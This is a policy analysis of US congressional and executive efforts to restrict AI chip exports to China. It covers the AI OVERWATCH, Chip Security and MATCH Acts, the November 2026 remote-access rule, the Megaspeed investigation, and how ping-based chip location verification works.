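After the H200 approval, supporters of tighter controls focused more on having Congress review chip sales to China. The AI OVERWATCH Act would have Congress review them roughly as it reviews arms sales. In FDD Action's *Request for Inclusion of AI Export Control Provisions in the FY2027 NDAA* (2026), 22 people asked congressional leaders on 17 June 2026 to put the act and four other measures into the next defence bill. FDD Action is the lobbying affiliate of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish think tank. The signatories included Feith, McGuire, ARI's executive director Eric Gastfriend, and analysts from the Heritage Foundation and the American Enterprise Institute. Neither Stapp nor anyone else from IFP signed.

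No large technology company signed either. The June proposals would have required cloud companies to check their customers' identities and block those tied to China, so Microsoft and Amazon had less to gain from them than from the GAIN AI Act.

The AI OVERWATCH Act has no right of first refusal, so Neuffer's complaints about backlogs and American buyers holding up exports don't apply to it. His warning that foreign customers would turn to other suppliers still applies, and Castro makes a similar argument against broad new restrictions.

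### Megaspeed and the change of mood

In November 2026 a criminal investigation drew attention away from the lobbying dispute. Megaspeed is a data-centre company in Singapore that investigators suspected of sending Nvidia chips to China. In a joint statement on 16 November, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said Commerce had opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the next month. BIS agents and Singaporean officials then inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department took the lead after that.

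A week before that statement, the New York Times had reported that the Commerce inquiry stopped suddenly in late 2025 after Nvidia intervened. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) summarises the accounts of unnamed officials. According to them, Nvidia's general counsel emailed BIS staff in August 2025 and said that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of the bureau, had given Nvidia permission to contact them about the case. The staff declined to meet him and forwarded the emails, and within hours Kessler told them to handle the case "strictly by the book". Commerce paused its work later that year at the Justice Department's request.

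If that account is accurate, Nvidia tried to talk to the people investigating one of its customers and claimed a senior official's approval for doing so. The account doesn't show that the attempt worked. The Justice Department's request is enough to explain the pause, although the joint statement did not mention the emails. *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* (黃, 2026) reports that Commerce officials deny that anyone senior told investigators to share information with Nvidia or interfered in the case, and that Megaspeed denies breaking the law. By 1 December prosecutors had announced no charges.

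Press reports also alleged that Alice Huang worked for Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denies, and that she had a close relationship with Jensen Huang. He resigned on 12 November and returned as chief executive 11 days later, according to *The Jensen Huang and Nvidia controversy* (Betz, 2026). *Jensen Huang tells Congress ‘national security must set the boundaries’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he told Congress on 1 December that Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China and that he did not believe he had given Alice Huang sensitive data.

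Restricting Megaspeed depended largely on the Commerce Department, which keeps the Entity List of foreign companies that need special permission to buy American technology. In mid-November, Megaspeed was still not on the list. Treasury had reportedly pushed to blacklist it, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "Commerce has the pen". Singapore, which asked Washington for help in September 2025, said it had received little. The two departments pointed instead to their wider record under Trump, with 17 people charged in six smuggling investigations.

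On 3 December 2026, exactly a year after his visit to lobby lawmakers, Huang testified before the Senate Banking Committee. Its Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said that if advanced chips were reaching China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Warren, the senior Democrat, accused Huang of repeatedly lying to justify his sales to China. Democrats will control both chambers from January, and MLex's *US scrutiny of Nvidia AI chip exports to continue despite Huang's resignation* reports that they were already investigating the sales and the administration's licences.

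Scott's opening statement was about smuggling, middlemen and remote access, while Warren also attacked the sales the administration had allowed. The two parties therefore seem to agree more on enforcing existing limits than on tightening them. In *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, Scissors and Wong (2026) of the American Enterprise Institute want lawmakers to close the loopholes that help China. The GAIN AI Act would have been a poor tool for that because it relied on sellers to identify Chinese buyers, and smugglers hide the buyer's identity.

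## Should Congress write chip controls into law, and which bills would do it?

The argument for a law starts from how easily the executive branch reversed its H20 and H200 policies in 2025. When BIS published its H200 rule in January 2026, Matt Pottinger told a congressional hearing that Congress needed to add guardrails "so that this mistake can't be repeated", according to BusinessWorld's *Trump's greenlight for Nvidia AI chips to China draws fire from lawmakers*. That March, Senator Banks called for stricter controls in law, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Chip Controls Must Pass Congress, China Hawk Banks Urges* (2026). The fullest legal analysis is *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (2026) by Khawam, who used to work on export controls as a State Department lawyer. This case for a statute comes from Pottinger, Banks and Khawam, not Stapp.

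Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to Secretary Lutnick on H20 Restrictions* uses an IFP report on the H20 by Tao Burga, Arushi Gupta and Tim Fist as evidence. The endorsements of the bills below come from other groups, and the letter's citation doesn't mean that IFP supports any of them.

### What a law would change

Supporters of writing chip controls into law are right that a statute is harder to undo than a BIS rule. A president needs Congress to repeal a statute, but he can have BIS replace a rule with a new one. BIS did this in January, when it stopped presuming that it would refuse H200 applications and began judging them case by case.

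Congress also has the power to act, because the Constitution lets it regulate commerce with foreign nations and the president's authority over chip exports comes from a statute. Khawam gives a close precedent from the defence bill for fiscal 1999. Congress was worried about technology reaching China, so it reclassified commercial satellites as defence articles and moved their licensing from the Commerce Department to the State Department.

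A law binds later presidents only if it lasts long enough. Congress is considering an 18-month ban on Blackwell-class chips. If the bill became law in December 2026 and the ban started then, it would end in June 2028, about seven months before Trump leaves office. It would restrain him for most of his remaining term but would not bind his successor unless Congress renewed it.

Supporters also want to stop presidents from trading controls away. Khawam writes that the US government used to treat national security controls as non-negotiable, and that the reversals of 2025 turned them into a flexible tool of trade policy. The White House wanted to keep that flexibility. David Sacks replied "Correct" to a social media post that called one of the bills an assault on presidential authority.

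The H200 offer is weak evidence for leaving the president room to bargain, though. Washington offered the chip, and Beijing told its technology companies to pause their orders. Chris McGuire, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks this was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic", in which case the offer mostly gave Beijing something to bargain with. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia has since stopped selling licensed H200s. Still, a president might want to offer chips in return for something more valuable, and under a ban without a waiver he would have to ask Congress first.

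A law might make planning easier for companies, depending on its design. BIS issued the AI diffusion rule in January 2025, announced that May that it would not enforce it, and formally rescinded most of it only in November 2026. In between, it was unclear which parts still applied, according to Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A fixed limit in statute would have spared companies this uncertainty, but congressional review of each sale would not, because every large order would have to wait for a political decision.

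Another worry is that chips improve faster than Congress legislates. Khawam warns that a ban can survive through inertia after the reasons for it have gone. That risk looks small over 18 months. Feith, who favours the controls, testified in June 2026 that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. Huawei's newest chip still lagged behind Nvidia's H100 from 2022. A limit just above the H200 would become pointless once China could make such chips in quantity, but those figures give no reason to expect that by mid-2028.

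### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The executive branch can also tighten controls without a new law. On 16 November 2026, BIS filed an interim final rule, a kind of rule that takes effect before public comment. It came into force three days later and deals with Chinese companies renting chips in data centres abroad, a practice the GAIN AI Act would not have covered.

Exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" computing power to companies from China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. A company's nationality depends on where its ultimate parent is headquartered. Computing power is significant above a total processing performance of 12 million, in one data centre or across several linked ones. That is roughly 760 H200s, or about 330 of the faster B200s. The rule also requires licences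 for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except for qualifying buyers headquartered in America.

Congress had by then spent 18 months on the Chip Security Act without passing it, so the executive was faster. But pressure from Congress and the press probably hastened the rule, which makes it weak evidence that Congress can leave the matter alone. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that the rule could help the department answer its critics, and Morrison Foerster noted predictions of intense congressional oversight. BIS released the rule less than two weeks after the midterm elections, during the Megaspeed affair.

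The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the remote access rule, not the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), according to BIS's own *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." A law that leaves the details to Commerce may therefore leave them to whichever part of the executive branch has the most influence at the time. A later administration could also withdraw the rule, as this one withdrew the diffusion rule.

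Existing law may limit what such a rule can do. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster thinks the rule's claims about the legal status of these earlier arrangements are open to dispute. Congress could settle such doubts, and the latest version of the AI OVERWATCH Act includes remote-access language backed by Senator Dave McCormick.

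### Freezing the limits or reviewing each sale

Senators Pete Ricketts, a Republican, and Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed the SAFE Chips Act in late 2025 to write chip controls into law, according to The Washington Post's *Trump's Nvidia decision puts spotlight on fight over chip exports*. The bill, which has the simplest design, would bar the administration from loosening existing limits for a set term. How strict such a freeze is depends on its date. A freeze on the policy of November 2025 would have kept the H200 out of China, but by February 2026 it would have left BIS free to license the chip.

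The AI OVERWATCH Act combines a freeze with a review. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced it on 19 December 2025, less than two weeks after the H200 approval. His committee passed it 42 to 2 in January. Banks and Warren introduced a Senate version on 30 April 2026. The House committee's text divides chips into two tiers.

The lower tier contains the H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X. Commerce would have to notify the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees at least 30 days before licensing their sale to China or another country of concern, or 60 days during the summer recess. Congress could stop the sale by passing a joint resolution within that time. Mast's first draft covered every chip at least as capable as the H20, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025). Under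 the January text, the H20 is a borderline case. Khawam thinks it probably falls below the limits on processing speed but may exceed those on memory bandwidth.

Congress would need a joint resolution to block a chip export, and the president could veto it, although Tom's Hardware's *Congress wants veto power over Trump administration for AI chip exports* describes the procedure as a veto for Congress. Overriding the president takes two-thirds of both chambers, which means 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. The procedure comes from the Arms Export Control Act, which has governed large weapons sales since 1976. Members of Congress have introduced about 300 resolutions against arms sales under that law, and none has blocked a sale.

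Congress does influence arms sales, but mostly before the formal notice. The State Department tells the committees about a planned sale in confidence, typically 20 to 40 days earlier. If a committee's chair or senior minority member objects, the department usually holds the sale back while they negotiate, though no law requires it to. In February 2025 the Trump administration ignored a hold and went ahead with $8 billion in arms sales to Israel. The AI OVERWATCH Act doesn't require an informal stage either, and Khawam doubts that one would develop under an administration that opposes the bill's purpose. Without one, the review would mainly give the public and the press 30 days' notice of a sale. This would be useful because the administration would have to defend each licence in public, but it would fall well short of giving Congress control over chip sales.

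The upper tier would constrain the president much more. Commerce would have to refuse every licence for chips more powerful than the H200, including the top Blackwells, and the president could not waive the ban. Arms sales law does allow emergency waivers, and the first Trump administration used them in 2019 to bypass Congress over sales to Saudi Arabia, so there is some reason to fear that waivers can undermine a statute. Khawam finds it defensible to leave a waiver out of the chip ban because he can't see what emergency would require sending advanced AI chips to China, Russia or Iran.

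The ban also covers any chip first marketed after 1 January 2026 that meets the lower tier's limits on processing performance or density. This would stop Nvidia from designing another chip like the H20 to fit just under the upper limit. But it could also ban a new chip with half the H200's speed while leaving the H200 itself eligible for a licence.

The House text would also cancel existing licences and freeze new ones until 14 days after the administration sends Congress a strategy for winning the AI race with China. The limits would then stay fixed for at least 24 months. After that, Commerce could change them if other agencies agreed and there was a finding that national security would not suffer. American cloud companies would get easier terms for supplying their own data centres abroad, much as in the November versions of the GAIN AI Act.

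Khawam would rather extend congressional review to frontier chips than ban them, because a review process can adapt when circumstances change. McGuire wants to prohibit all AI chip exports to China because he thinks no permissive policy can be enforced. Congress can rarely override a veto, so a review of Blackwell sales would leave the decision with the president, and Congress would have to pass a ban to make that decision itself.

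The Senate softened the bill by shortening the term from two years to 18 months, according to Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026), a news report that his office republished. Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) presents the bill as putting Trump's own policy into law, which is a shrewd way to win Republican support. For less advanced chips, Commerce would have to certify to Congress that an export would not reduce American supply, divert factory capacity or give unauthorised users remote access. The January rule asks companies for similar promises, so the main change is that officials would have to certify these points themselves. Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security found that the January certifications faced "significant verification challenges". Those challenges would remain if Congress put the certifications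 into a statute, although the requirements would be harder to repeal.

### The Chip Security Act and location verification

Neither tier stops a smuggler who never applies for a licence. The Chip Security Act is meant to catch chips that leave their approved destination. Its first version, which Rep. Huizenga's office published in May 2025 (*Chip Security Act*, 2025), gave Commerce 180 days to require location verification on exported chips. The version the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 allows a year. It would require a mechanism that can reliably show whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination, "to the maximum extent practicable", using techniques that are feasible when the law is enacted.

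The bill accepts several kinds of mechanism. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), an earlier draft from July 2025, lists four, and the March text keeps the same general approach:

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site;
- periodic certifications by an American-headquartered company that it still controls all its chips;
- "ping-based" verification, in which a chip answers a signal from a trusted server;
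- other mechanisms that the Secretary of Commerce approves.

Rehman (2026) writes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that one of these options is enough and that Commerce decides which. Rehman says she has no legal training, but she makes a sound point about the first option. "Periodic" inspections need not be unannounced, and an owner who knows the date can arrange for the chips to be there. The bill could therefore result in anything from continuous electronic checks to an annual visit and paperwork.

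A ping works by timing. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server measures how long the answer takes. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so the chip can be no farther away than

maximum distance = 300 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2.

If a server in Singapore gets a response 10 milliseconds after contacting a chip, the chip is within 1,500 kilometres. A response from Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 17 milliseconds, or 26 through optical fibre, where light travels about a third slower.

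A smuggler can delay a chip's response but can't speed it up, so the chip can seem farther away than it is but not closer. A slow response therefore proves little, because the chip might be in China or on a congested network in Singapore. The method needs servers fairly close to the approved sites, and someone has to investigate chips that respond late or not at all. It also fails if a smuggler extracts the secret key and leaves another device in Singapore to respond in the chip's place. Location checks can't detect a Chinese company renting a chip that stays in Malaysia, which is a separate problem that the rule on remote access addresses.

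The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Newsroom America's account of Foster's interview with MIT Technology Review, adds that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

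Foster has an interest in the bill, so his account alone would be weak evidence, but Nvidia's later conduct supports his account. On 30 November the company announced that it would require "neocloud" customers (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for government audits. The association could still be right that nobody has tested such tracking at the scale the bill would involve. But the bill also allows inspections and certifications, so doubts about pings are more a reason for Commerce to choose carefully among these methods than a reason to reject the bill.

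Security is the more serious objection. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* compares the mechanism to the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the Clinton administration promoted and that had a built-in way for the authorities to read messages. In 1994 an AT&T researcher found a major flaw in it, and the project collapsed. The comparison is loose, because a ping measures a delay and doesn't expose the data a chip is processing. Still, any software that answers outside requests gives attackers something new to probe, and a flaw in it could affect every chip that uses it.

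The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* replies that the bill "explicitly forbids" back doors and kill switches. That overstates the clause it quotes, which only bars reading the bill as *requiring* mechanisms that hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Commerce could not use the bill to demand a kill switch, but the clause doesn't stop a manufacturer from installing one.

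### The fiscal 2027 defence bill

By July 2026 the AI OVERWATCH Act and the Chip Security Act were moving through Congress alongside a third bill, the MATCH Act, which would restrict companies such as the Dutch firm ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron from selling and servicing chipmaking equipment in China. Allied governments would have 150 days to align their own controls. IFP's researchers made their case against chip sales conditional on stronger equipment controls, so the MATCH Act comes closest of the three to what they asked for, though that does not amount to an endorsement of its text.

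Senators planned to add all three to their version of the NDAA. Beijing objected within days, and its embassy in Washington warned of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The Senate bill then stalled, as Democrats opposed its cost and the Iran war. The House passed its own version on 22 July by 219 to 206, according to MeriTalk.

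On 3 December, shortly before opening the hearing with Jensen Huang, Tim Scott gave the three bills the last approval they needed. His Senate Banking Committee oversees export controls. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the bills in the package. Negotiators had by then weakened the MATCH Act, so that ASML and others would need American permission to service restricted machines in China instead of facing an outright ban. The SAFE Chips Act is not part of the package, although the Blackwell ban would have some of the same effects.

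None of this was law by 7 December. Banks was still urging the Senate to pass the defence bill without delay, and he told an audience in California that over 60% of Americans opposed sending China the highest-end chips. The survey he cited found that 57% favoured strict limits on those sales and 36% opposed them, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026). Scott said the same day that the three bills could accompany the next legislation to reach the president, according to EconoTimes' *Scott Seeks Nvidia Board Testimony as Lawmakers Examine How Chips Reached China* (2026). Negotiators had removed the GAIN AI Act at the same stage a year earlier, but this time the leaders of both chambers had agreed to the measures beforehand.
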